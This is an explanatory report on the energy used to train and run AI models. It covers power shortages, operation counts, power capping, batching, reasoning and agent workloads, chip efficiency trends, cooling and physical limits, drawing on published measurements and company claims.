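A shortage at particular sites would affect the largest laboratories first, because only they need gigawatts in one place. They might have to split or shrink their biggest training runs, but university groups would notice little. If power were scarce almost everywhere, however, research outside the leading companies could shrink for a year or more before progress in the best models slowed.

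### Safety pauses and other causes of a slow year

A slow year for frontier models could have causes other than a power shortage. In 2026, for example, companies paused or delayed some training for safety reasons. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

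These pauses can look like a power shortage from outside because both delay new models, but a company that pauses training for safety still has electricity and working chips, which it may be able to use for its customers. In a power shortage, it has less compute for everything, and prices for renting compute are likely to rise. A chip shortage or a surge in demand would also raise prices, so the increase in 2026 does not show that a power shortage was the cause.

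## Training and running models with less energy

A laboratory that can't get more electricity can try to do more computing with the electricity it has. Changing software is usually the fastest way, because it works on chips the laboratory already owns and needs no permit or grid connection. An engineer can lower a GPU's clock speed with a single command, while adjusting the software that serves a model may take weeks. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre in Massachusetts, has limited how much power the GPUs in all its systems can draw. "We can deploy this intervention today," its researcher Vijay Gadepally said in MIT's *New tools are available to help reduce the energy that AI models devour* (2023). A new model design has to wait for the next training run, but that wait is still shorter than the time it takes to build most power lines.

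Where power is the limit, using less energy per reply also lets a data centre give more replies, provided it has enough chips.

### Counting the operations

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. For each parameter, the chip does one multiplication and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Generating text therefore takes about:

operations per token = 2 × active parameters

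In a dense model, all the parameters are active. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 200 billion operations per token, or 100 trillion for a reply of 500 tokens.

Training takes about three times as many operations per token. After the model has processed some text, the chips work backwards through its layers to find how each parameter should change. At every layer they calculate the adjustments to that layer's parameters and also the error to pass back to the layer before, which together take about four operations per parameter. Adding the original two gives:

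training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

A dense model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens, would need about 10²⁶ operations, the scale of recent frontier runs.

Both rules leave out some of the computation in attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text. The rules also estimate operations rather than energy. When a GPU writes a reply, it spends much of its time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory, and it still draws power while waiting. Some of the largest energy savings come from reducing this wait without changing the number of operations.

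### Training with fewer operations

According to the training rule, halving either a model's parameters or its training tokens halves the work of training it. *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (McDonald, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that the developers of BERT, an early Google language model, doubled the number of training batches and gained about 1% on one benchmark. A researcher might give up that 1% more readily than a company competing for customers. Long training can also save energy later. If a developer halves a model's size and doubles its training data, training takes the same number of operations, but each reply takes half as many.

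A mixture-of-experts model can grow without a matching increase in operations because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its designers replace large blocks of the model with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The chips skip the others, and in training they adjust only the experts that processed the token. The parameter count in the training rule is therefore the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token. One of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, so training it takes about 18 billion operations per token, compared with 192 billion for the dense 32-billion-parameter version.

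Mixture-of-experts models reduce energy use by less than they reduce operations. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured 46 models on two generations of Nvidia GPU. The 30-billion-parameter mixture model used 72% less energy per generated token than the dense 32-billion model, while doing over 90% fewer operations. A larger Qwen mixture, with 235 billion parameters and 22 billion active, used more energy than the dense model because it needed more GPUs to hold all its experts. These measurements are of inference, but the experts have to be stored during training too. A mixture model also usually needs more total parameters than a dense model to give equally good answers, so comparing two models of the same total size overstates the mixture's savings.

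Lower-precision arithmetic uses less energy per operation. Storing a number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data that has to move between memory and processor, and chips built for 8-bit arithmetic also use less energy for each multiplication. But a training step changes most parameters by a tiny amount, which may be lost when the result is rounded to 8 bits. Developers therefore do the large multiplications in 8 bits but keep a more precise copy of the parameters for the updates. Because the rest of the work stays at higher precision, the percentage of energy saved overall is smaller than the percentage saved on the multiplications.

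There may be more energy to save in experiments and failed runs than in final training runs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the total energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The whole project used about 12.3 GWh, including 1.9 GWh for the final training runs. Excluding synthetic data generation, experiments and failed runs took 82% of GPU time. The share was about half in an earlier project by some of the same researchers, which had fewer training stages. Each stage has its own settings to test. For Olmo 3, development took more than 90% of the computing at every stage after the initial training on text.

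Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory try to stop weak training runs early. Their software predicts how well each version of a model will perform from how fast it is learning. If a team starts 100 versions and stops 90 of them a tenth of the way through, it does the work of 19 full runs instead of 100. That is close to the 80% saving the laboratory reports, although the figure comes from MIT's news article and applies to choosing settings for a model. Much of Olmo 3's development went on other work, such as testing mixtures of data. Early stopping can also discard a design that learns slowly at first but would have performed best.

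### Power caps and clock speeds

The power a chip's circuits use for calculation is roughly proportional to the clock frequency times the square of the voltage. A slower clock allows a lower voltage, so power falls faster than speed. If frequency and voltage both drop by 10%, power drops by 27% (0.9³ is 0.73). The job takes at most 11% longer, and its energy falls by about 19%.

But a GPU also draws some power regardless of how much it calculates, and a slower job draws it for longer. Below a certain speed, this extra energy outweighs the saving from running slower. *The Joule Point* (2026) defines its title term as the power cap at which a task uses the least energy. On every GPU tested, lowering the cap first reduced the energy per task and then increased it.

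McDonald and colleagues, most of them at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tested caps on Nvidia V100 GPUs, which normally draw up to 250 watts.

| Task | Power cap | Extra time | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training BERT on 16 GPUs | 150 W | 8.5% | 12.3% |
| Training BERT, average over clusters of different sizes | 150 W | 6.8% | 13.7% |
| Running BERT | 200 W | 8.2% | 12.0% |
| Running BERT | 150 W | 22.7% | 24.2% |
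| Running BERT | 100 W | 114% | 11.0% |

MIT's 2023 article reports a better, often-quoted result from the same laboratory, a 12 to 15% energy saving for about 3% more time. It mentions a BERT training run that went from 80 hours to 82. The paper supports the energy saving but not the 3%, because a 150-watt cap lengthened training by more than twice that in its tests. A 200-watt cap added almost no time but saved less energy.

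Capping GPUs' power slows training, so a company needs more chips to do the same work in the same time. In the average training result, each GPU draws about 19% less power and works about 6% more slowly. A company with a fixed power supply could therefore run 24% more GPUs and train 16% more, counting only the GPUs' own electricity, but a company that is short of chips would lose 6% of its output. Capping doesn't affect the model's quality, because the chips do the same calculations.

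The best power cap depends on the chip. McDonald and colleagues saw larger savings on the newer A100 but none on the T4, a small GPU that already runs at 70 watts. A cap has no effect when a chip draws less than the limit. *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI* (Zhao, Samsi and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 123,000 jobs on an MIT supercomputer, about 20,000 of them capped at 60% of full power. The capped jobs drew less power and ran cooler. However, three-quarters of all the jobs averaged under 95 watts, far below the cap of about 150 watts, so the cap can only have affected the heavier ones. The researchers also did not assign the caps at random. They warn that users who notice slower jobs might submit more of them.

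The same problem arises when language models generate text. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, ran five small models on an H200, a GPU rated at 700 watts. It usually drew less than 300 watts while generating text, so even a 280-watt cap changed almost nothing. Lowering the GPU's clock speed instead saved up to 32% of the energy and slowed generation by less than 1%, because the GPU was mostly waiting for memory. The saving fell below 10% for some models when the GPU generated many long replies at once. The software in these tests left the GPU idle between steps, so a well-tuned commercial server would probably save less. *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (2026) likewise found that lowering the clock speed saves more energy than capping power, but with results that vary more from one program to another.

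Newer training methods also leave room to save energy. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program scores them and the GPUs then adjust the model, so one group of GPUs often waits for another. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, who work at Nvidia, found clock settings that saved up to 28% of GPU energy while reducing speed by less than 2% (*Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Finding the best setting takes test runs, which also use energy. When their software chose the settings during training instead, it saved up to 17%.

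### Answering more requests with the same electricity

Batching, or processing several requests together, produces the largest measured energy savings in inference. To generate a token, a GPU has to read all the model's active parameters from memory. With 32 requests in a batch, it can read them once and use them for all 32. Ma and colleagues found that going from one request at a time to 32 cut energy per token by more than 95%. Commercial services already batch requests, so they have less left to gain. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut energy per token to between a third and a fifth of what smaller batches used. The answers are just as good, but each user waits longer for them.

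Memory limits the size of a batch, because the GPU has to store data for every request in it. When running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, one H100 could handle only 64 requests at a time. Two H100s could handle 2,048, and energy per token at the best setting fell by 68%.

The data stored for each conversation, called the key-value cache, contains the results that attention needs from earlier tokens. Without it, the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token, so writing a 500-token reply would mean processing about 125,000 tokens instead of 500. Almost every service already uses this cache, and many can also share it between requests. If thousands of people send a chatbot the same long instructions or document, the service can process that text once and keep the result. Ma and colleagues measured 10 to 14 millijoules per input token when the GPU had to process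 it, and under 0.5 when a standard model could reuse a stored result. Reuse does not change the answer, but it only helps when the beginning of the text is identical.

Quantization stores a trained model's parameters in fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and faster to read from memory, though the chips may have to convert numbers back and forth as they calculate. In tests by Chung and colleagues, 8-bit models used a median of 11% less energy than 16-bit ones with batches of more than 64 requests, but they used 30% more with batches of 8 to 16, because the conversions took extra work and the GPU was partly idle. Chung and colleagues measured time and energy but not accuracy. Rounding the parameters can make answers worse, especially below 8 bits, so developers have to test each quantized model on the work it will do.

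Developers can also distil a large model into a smaller one that takes less energy to run. *Small is Sufficient* (da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues, 2025) measured TinyViT, a distilled image classifier. It used about two-thirds less energy than the best classifier in the comparison, which has nearly 15 times as many parameters. Both scored about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Language models cover a much wider range of tasks, so a small one can match the large model it was distilled from on common questions and still fail on rare ones.

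Speculative decoding also uses a small model, but only to guess the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. The large model keeps the guesses that match its own choices, up to the first mismatch, which it replaces. If it accepts three out of four guesses, it has read its parameters once for several tokens instead of once for each. With strict checking, the text is as good as the large model would have written alone. Rejected guesses waste computation, so the method helps least when large batches already keep the chips busy. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google uses speculative decoding for its Gemini assistant, but gives no separate figure for the energy it saves.

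Routing sends easy questions to a small model, or to a mode that answers without long reasoning. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen 3 32B used 95 joules for an average chat reply and 2,192 for a difficult science question with reasoning turned on. If a service used 2,192 joules on every question, answering 80% of them for 95 joules instead would cut its average to about 514 joules, a saving of 77%. This is an upper estimate, because easy questions need less reasoning and would have used less than 2,192 joules to begin with. The loss of quality depends on how often the router misclassifies hard questions as easy, and users may not notice when it does.

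### Google's measurement of a Gemini prompt

Most of these results come from tests on a few GPUs, but Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured a service in normal use. They found that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, as much as a 100-watt television uses in about nine seconds.

They identified all the models behind the app, including those that direct prompts and rank answers. They measured the electricity used by the machines that ran those models, added the data centre's overhead and divided the total by the number of prompts. For comparison, they also made a calculation closer to academic benchmarks, counting only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres.

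| Use of electricity | Full count (Wh per prompt) | Narrow count (Wh per prompt) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 | Not counted |
| Machines waiting in reserve | 0.02 | Not counted |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 | Not counted |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The choice of what to count changes the result 2.4-fold, which helps explain why published estimates differ so much. Elsworth and colleagues list several: Alex de Vries estimated in 2023 that a GPT-3.5 prompt used about 3 watt-hours, Epoch AI estimated 0.3 for ChatGPT in 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 without saying what it covered. Google's full count covers only text and leaves out the internet connection, the user's device and the training of the models. In tests by Chung and colleagues, making a short video took between 7 and 322 watt-hours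 of GPU energy, as much as 30 to 1,300 median Gemini prompts.

Google's energy use per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Google attributes a factor of 23 to improvements in its models and 1.4 to keeping its machines busier, together a factor of about 32. The model improvements include mixture-of-experts designs, lower precision and distilled versions such as Gemini Flash, but Google does not report how much each contributed.

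Google's definition of the median could account for part of the fall. Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models by that average, and reports the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. Suppose a small model uses 0.2 watt-hours per prompt and a large one uses 5. If the small model's share of prompts rises from 49% to 51%, the median drops from 5 to 0.2, although total energy hardly changes. The paper doesn't break down the results by model, so we can't tell whether this happened. A 33-fold fall also implies that the median prompt used about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. That is well above de Vries's estimate for an older model, so Google may have started from an unusually inefficient service.

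A median also isn't enough to calculate Gemini's total energy use. Google chose the median because a small number of prompts, some of them very long, use a disproportionate amount of energy and would pull up the average. The median is therefore a fair guide to the energy used by an ordinary question. But anyone planning a power supply needs the average and the number of prompts, and Google did not publish the average. Outsiders can't check the median either, because it depends on Google's internal records. It is good evidence that a short text prompt uses little electricity, but much weaker evidence of Gemini's total use.

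### Choosing a smaller model

Many organisations choose AI models from public collections. Da Silva Barros and colleagues estimated how choosing smaller models would affect energy use. For each of the most popular kinds of task on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, they compared the model with the best score to a smaller one that scored nearly as well. They measured the energy each model used, or estimated it from the number of parameters if the model was too big to run.

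On average, the smaller models used 65.8% less energy and scored 3.9% lower. The average hides large differences between tasks.

| Task | Parameters, best model | Parameters, smaller model | Energy saved | Loss of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 11 billion | 0.7 billion | 75% | 0.3% |
| Writing code | 33 billion | 7 billion | 64% | 1.3% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 14 billion | 7 billion | 36% | 18% |

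Translation is a mature task on which small models have caught up. In mathematics, extra size still bought a much better score.

Most people do not use the best model, so switching to an efficient one would save less energy than if they did. Da Silva Barros and colleagues estimate that AI would use 27.8% less energy for inference if everyone using a model larger than the efficient one switched to it. They estimate the saving at 31.9 TWh worldwide in 2025, about a fifth of what the IEA estimates AI-focused data centres used that year. Scores would rise by 4% on average, because many popular models are old and do worse than smaller, newer ones. If everyone switched to the best model instead, energy use would more than double.

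The comparisons between models are more reliable than the world total. The researchers weighted the tasks by downloads, but a downloaded model may never be run, or may be run a million times a day, and people use ChatGPT and Gemini without downloading a model. Large companies also have reasons to save computing, and Google already gives many users its smaller models, so some of the 31.9 TWh may already have been saved. Most of the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, before long reasoning became common.

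### Long reasoning and agents

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Chung and colleagues found that answering a graduate-level science question this way took an average of 4,625 joules of GPU energy (1.3 watt-hours), 25 times the 184 joules for an ordinary chat reply. That increase is enough to cancel most of the yearly fall Google reported.

The reasoning answers were about ten times as long, and each token also took more energy. Long answers take up more GPU memory, so fewer requests fit in a batch. Qwen 3 32B could handle 512 chats at a time but only 128 reasoning problems, and it used twice as much energy per token on the problems. Some of the gap is due to the questions, since any model would need a longer answer for a hard science problem than for small talk. If the rest of the data centre adds as much as it does for Gemini, a reasoning answer uses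 about 2.2 watt-hours, or nine times as much as the median Gemini prompt.

Reasoning also increases the energy used in training. According to Morrison and colleagues, the last stages of training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 used 98 megawatt-hours, 17 times as much as the roughly 6 used for the version that answers directly. Generating practice answers, which averaged over 10,000 tokens, took 87% of the reasoning version's 98 megawatt-hours. The GPUs that adjusted the model sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for those answers. Training the base model that both versions share took about 1,500 megawatt-hours, so reasoning added only around 6% to the energy used in the final runs. It would add more at a company that does much more reinforcement learning.

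An agent may use far more energy than a single answer, because it calls a model repeatedly. Chung and colleagues did not test agents, and Google's median is a poor guide to them, so their energy use can only be estimated roughly. Suppose an agent works for four hours and writes 50 tokens a second, or 720,000 tokens in all. At the 0.31 joules per token that Qwen 3 32B used for reasoning, the GPUs would need 62 watt-hours. With the same data-centre overhead as Gemini, the total would be about 107 watt-hours, as much as 450 median Gemini prompts. The total would be higher for a larger model or for an agent that starts several others to work in parallel, and lower for an agent that spends half its time waiting for other programs.

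Agents also read much more than they write. At each step, the model needs the instructions, the files and the record of earlier steps. An agent that reads an average of 50,000 tokens at each of 200 steps reads 10 million tokens in total. Processing all of them from scratch would take up to 39 watt-hours at the rates Ma and colleagues measured on small models with shorter texts. Most of the text stays the same between steps, so reusing stored results from earlier steps would cut that to less than 2 watt-hours. If a service deletes those results while the agent waits for another program, it has to process the text again.

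## More efficient chips and cooling

The main argument for putting hardware first is that more efficient chips save electricity on every model they run, without changing the answers if they do the same arithmetic as the old chips. Most software savings apply to one model or service at a time, and engineers often have to find them again when the model changes.

In practice, a model's answers can change, because some of the largest efficiency gains have come from using shorter, less precise numbers. Bill Dally of Nvidia said in November 2024 that his company's chips lose no accuracy at inference, according to the National Academies workshop record *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025). But Ibarra, Quilici and Shan of SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, report in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) that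 models on Nvidia GPUs lose some quality when they run in 4-bit rather than 8-bit numbers.

### Where a chip's energy goes

A chip uses very little energy for the multiplication and addition it does for each parameter. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that Nvidia's H100 can do up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. At that rate, one operation takes about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the multiplication and addition together take about 1.4.

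Fetching the parameter from memory can take over a hundred times as much. The H100's memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second. In tests with small language models, *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) recorded a median power draw of 312.5 watts on this chip. The energy the chip uses while one number arrives is roughly:

energy per number = power × bytes per number ÷ bytes per second

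For a 16-bit (two-byte) number, that comes to about 190 picojoules. This is a rough figure for the whole chip, including circuits that draw power while idle, so the memory access itself takes less.

Much of the energy needed to move data is due to the distance it travels. A chip sends a bit by charging or discharging a wire, and a longer wire takes more energy. The circuits that multiply and add sit micrometres apart, while the main memory is on separate chips thousands of times further away. Reading from memory takes further energy because the memory chip has to open a whole row of cells to read a few of them.

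Batching spreads this energy over many requests, so in a batch of 128, the 190 picojoules fall to about 1.5 per request, close to the energy used by the arithmetic. This helps explain why two speakers at the National Academies workshop seemed to disagree. Vivienne Sze of MIT said that moving data uses much more energy than computing. Dally said that most of the energy in a large cluster goes to computation, because Nvidia had made communication between chips so efficient. Sze's point fits a model writing one reply at a time, while Dally's fits training, in which chips reuse each number many times.

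### How chips became more efficient

Shorter numbers save even more energy in arithmetic than in data movement. A multiplier works much like long multiplication on paper, so halving the digits in both numbers cuts the work to about a quarter. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, which is too few for most models, so chips usually store a shared scale for each small group of numbers.

Specialised matrix units reduce the overhead of arithmetic, such as handling instructions and fetching data. An ordinary processor reads and schedules an instruction for every few operations, which can take more energy than the operations themselves. A matrix unit multiplies two small grids of numbers with one instruction. Multiplying two 16-by-16 grids takes 8,192 operations on 512 input numbers, so the unit does 16 operations for each number it fetches. Dally told the workshop that this kind of overhead had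 fallen below 10%.

Engineers have also moved memory closer to the processor and made it faster. Nvidia's H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100 but has more memory, and its memory is 43% faster. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs* found that the H200 used 16% to 39% less energy per token than the H100 on the same small models. The saving was smallest under heavy load, when the H100 was already spreading its fixed energy use over more work. The two chips differ in other ways too, so the faster memory may not account for the whole saving.

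Better manufacturing puts more transistors on a chip, but its importance is disputed. Dally estimated that AI hardware became 1,250 times more efficient between 2012 and 2024. He said the gains came from better number formats, as chips went from 32 bits to 4, rather than from smaller transistors. Poore (2024) reports in *Andlinger Center conference unpacks AI’s double-edged role in the clean energy transition* that Tom Gray made a similar point at a Princeton conference. Gray and Dally both work at Nvidia, so Gray's account is not independent support.

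Epoch AI's data suggest a gain well short of Dally's 1,250-fold. Efficiency at 16 bits grew about 40% a year, which would be a 57-fold gain over 12 years without any change of format. Going from 32 bits to 4 means halving the number of bits three times, and each halving roughly doubles a chip's output, so the change of format would multiply that gain by about 8. The combined gain would be about 450-fold, with formats accounting for about a third of it on a logarithmic scale.

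Some of the 57-fold gain may come from number formats, because older GPUs had no fast 16-bit mode, and matrix units account for part of the rest. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Robi Rahman of Epoch AI attributes the growth in 16-bit performance to rising transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and specialised design. Number formats were probably the largest single source of recent gains, but having more transistors also contributed.

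The disagreement affects forecasts because engineers have little room left to shorten numbers. Dally called the gains from number formats and more complex instructions "largely mined out". He expected the next gains to come from sparsity, or skipping multiplications by zero. Zeros are scattered irregularly through a model, and a chip can use as much energy finding them as it saves by skipping them. Nvidia's current hardware therefore requires them to follow a regular pattern. Dally said chips that exploit sparsity well still needed more research.

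### The 40% trend and the newest chips

At 40% a year, efficiency doubles in 2.06 years, which matches the two years given on the 2024 Epoch page. However, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) combines the same 40% with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would be only 29% a year. Over five years, 40% growth gives a 5.4-fold gain and 29% gives a 3.6-fold gain. The 2026 page also puts Nvidia's B200, from 2024, at about three times the efficiency of the A100, from 2020. That is growth of about 32% a year, nearer the slower rate.

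Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, went into full production in 2026. Nvidia lists Rubin's peak speed as 4,000 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 17,500 trillion with 8-bit and 35,000 trillion with 4-bit. CUDO Compute, a company that rents out GPUs, gives Rubin's rated power in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* as 2,300 watts, more than three times the H100's 700. The table divides speed by rated power. The H100's 8-bit figure is calculated by doubling its 16-bit figure.

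| Number format | H100, 2022 (trillion operations per joule) | Rubin, 2026 (trillion operations per joule) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 | 1.7 | 6% |
| 8-bit | 2.8 | 7.6 | 28% |
| Shortest format on each chip | 2.8 (8-bit) | 15.2 (4-bit) | 53% |

Rubin is ahead of the 40% trend only if the comparison includes the change from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. At 16 bits, efficiency has barely improved in four years. Nvidia may have chosen this, since it could have used more of the chip for 16-bit arithmetic if customers had wanted it. But once developers have switched to 4-bit numbers, they can't count on another gain from them. The 8-bit row, at 28%, is probably the best guide to what engineers can achieve without shortening numbers.

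Buyers also have to check whether a chip's peak speed depends on sparsity. Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for inference with sparsity, compared with the 35,000 trillion without it shown in the table. Nvidia also lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100 MW site, or 2,500 watts of site power per GPU. If the rating of 2,300 watts is right, that leaves only 200 watts per GPU for other processors, the network and cooling, so the GPUs probably can't all run at full power at once.

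Google's chips are harder to check because the company announced ratios rather than power ratings. In *Ironwood*, Google claims that its Ironwood chip has twice the performance per watt of the previous generation. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, claims up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt for its successors, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. The new chips have built-in 4-bit arithmetic and Ironwood does not, so some of the latest doubling may come from the shorter format. Tom's Hardware reports that the TPU 8t's 4-bit speed is about a third of Rubin's, but a slower chip can still be more efficient if it draws less power.

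Vahdat also writes that Google's data centres deliver six times as much computing per unit of electricity as they did five years earlier. That is a gain of 43% a year, close to Epoch's trend. The figure covers the whole building, but it is Google's own, and Vahdat does not explain how the company measured computing.

### Claims and measurements in use

A chip reaches its peak performance only when every arithmetic circuit always has data to work on. This rarely happens when chips generate text, so the efficiency gain from a newer chip can be much smaller or larger in actual use than the specifications suggest.

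In the best independent comparison of the H100 and the B200, Chung and colleagues ran each GPU at the setting that used the least energy per token while meeting the same speed requirement. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, and the median saving was 35%. That saving means about 1.5 times as many tokens per joule, a gain of 24% a year over the two years between the chips.

The results vary widely around the median. At best the B200 used 82% less energy, on a large reasoning model, and at worst 53% more. Its larger memory lets a big model fit on fewer GPUs, which then exchange less data, while a small model leaves much of the chip idle. In one comparison, eight H100s used 33% less energy than two B200s to run a 235-billion-parameter model, because the H100s could process 192 requests at a time and the B200s only 64. *The 1/W Law* (2026) gives a higher gain, 2.8 times as many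 tokens per joule for a 70-billion-parameter model, but it uses calculated rather than measured performance for the B200.

Manufacturers publish much larger numbers for entire racks. In February 2026 Nvidia claimed that the GB300, a rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs, produces up to 50 times the output per megawatt of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. That figure uses data from SemiAnalysis and includes software improvements. Nvidia claims that Rubin produces up to 10 times the output per megawatt of the GB200, an earlier Blackwell rack. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reports the same ratio from its own test with the model DeepSeek R1. But *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) gives 5.4 times for the same model, based on early hardware samples.

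| Newer and older system | Output per unit of energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| B200 and H100 | 1.5 times (0.65 to 5.6) | Chung and colleagues, median of 72 measured comparisons |
| B200 and H100 | 2.8 times | *The 1/W Law*, calculated |
| GB300 and Hopper | Up to 50 times | Nvidia, using SemiAnalysis data |
| Rubin and GB200 | 5.4 times | Ibarra and colleagues, early samples |
| Rubin and GB200 | 10 times | CoreWeave, at one chosen speed |
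| Rubin and GB300 | Up to 30 times | Nvidia, at one chosen speed |

The choice of speed explains much of the difference. Near a rack's top speed, batches get smaller and energy per token rises steeply, so a new rack looks far better when the comparison is made at a speed the old one can barely reach than at an ordinary speed. Nvidia obtained its 30-fold result at 160 tokens per second per user on AgentX, a test that replays recorded sessions of a coding agent. SemiAnalysis, which designed the test, had not yet reviewed the result, and the first AgentX results SemiAnalysis published did not include Rubin (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*).

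A customer that needs such speeds may get a gain of that size, but a company that processes documents overnight won't. The 5.4-fold figure is a more cautious guide to Rubin, although it covers only one model and the software is still improving.

Another independent test supports the claim that Blackwell is much more energy-efficient than Hopper. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) counts how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt, using measured rather than rated power. It excludes the power used by ordinary processors, the network and cooling. Nvidia tuned the software for its Blackwell entries, while the testers set up the older H200 themselves, so the results may exaggerate the gap. SemiAnalysis has published independent results for Google's chips, which show up to 50% more performance per dollar than the B200, but these results don't include energy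 use.

Peak arithmetic speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's index rates chips by their arithmetic, their memory and the links between chips. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing capacity alone.

### Cooling

Better cooling lowers power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total electricity use to the electricity used by its computing equipment. If a site lowers its PUE from 1.4 to 1.1, its total energy use falls by 1 − 1.1 ÷ 1.4, or 21%, for the same computing. With a fixed power supply, it could do 27% more computing. After that, even perfect cooling and power conversion would save only 9% of the remaining energy. Chips whose efficiency follows the 40%-a-year trend improve by 27% in under nine months.

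Much of the saving comes from removing chillers, the refrigeration machines that cool a data centre's air or water below the outdoor temperature. Liquid carries far more heat than the same volume of air, so even warm liquid can keep a chip at a safe temperature. Nvidia specifies liquid at 45°C for its Rubin racks. That is hotter than the outdoor air in most places nearly all year, so radiators can release the heat outdoors using only pumps and fans.

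Energy Magazine (2026), relaying Nvidia's plans, reports that this removes the need for chillers and cuts water use 300-fold compared with air cooling. These figures may be unreliable, because the magazine also reports that Rubin has up to 100 times the performance per watt of Blackwell, which is ten times the figure on Nvidia's product page.

A lower PUE does not always mean lower energy use. Dally told the workshop that operators can lower the ratio by running their chips hotter, but hot transistors leak more current. Suppose a server draws 1,000 watts at a PUE of 1.20, for a total of 1,200 watts. If the operator runs it hotter, PUE might fall to 1.12 while leakage raises the server's draw to 1,080 watts. The total would rise to about 1,210 watts. Dally would prefer to compare a site's total power with the operations it performs, which would count savings in both chips and cooling.

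### Unconventional computing

If most of the energy goes to moving data, one answer is to compute where the data already is. In an analog in-memory chip, each parameter is the conductance of a tiny component in a grid, meaning how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. The current through each component is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents in each column add up on a shared wire:

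current in a column = sum of (voltage × conductance) over the rows

This performs a column of multiplications and additions in one step, without moving the parameters. But small variations between components cause errors, and converting the currents back into digital numbers takes energy. Sze listed manufacturing cost, yield (the share of chips that work), robustness, cooling and scaling among the obstacles to this and related ways of reducing data movement.

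Neuromorphic chips copy features of the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. In many designs, a circuit uses energy mainly when a signal reaches it. Tamar Eilam of IBM described a brain-inspired prototype that was extremely efficient but could run only small models, because it keeps everything in memory on the chip. On-chip memory takes up a lot of space. Google's TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of it, so holding a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter would take about 1,300 of these chips.

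Optical links already carry data over long distances between computers, and they are the closest of these technologies to widespread use inside AI clusters. The energy needed to send a bit through an optical fibre barely depends on distance, while in a wire it rises with length. Miloš Popovic of Ayar Labs, which makes optical links, reported a 20-fold gain in energy efficiency from the company's own experiments with optically connected GPUs. He also said in late 2024 that manufacturers needed another two to three years before the technology could have a large effect. Optical links save energy on communication but leave the arithmetic and most memory access unchanged. Doing the arithmetic with light is a separate and much less mature idea.

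None of the workshop's examples was measured on a frontier model, and most of the prototypes were at an early stage. A company that needs more computing before 2030 can't count on them, except possibly optical links. The research may still prove useful later, especially if gains from conventional chips slow down. Stephen Kosonocky of AMD, an Nvidia competitor, told the Princeton conference that conventional techniques were "quickly running out of steam".

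### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum for the energy needed to erase a bit of information:

minimum energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule could erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. This minimum is called the Landauer limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer.

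A Rubin GPU at its 4-bit peak uses about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, 23 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, closing that gap would take 50 years. An operation erases more than one bit, so the real gap is smaller, but even at 100 bits per operation, closing it would take 37 years.

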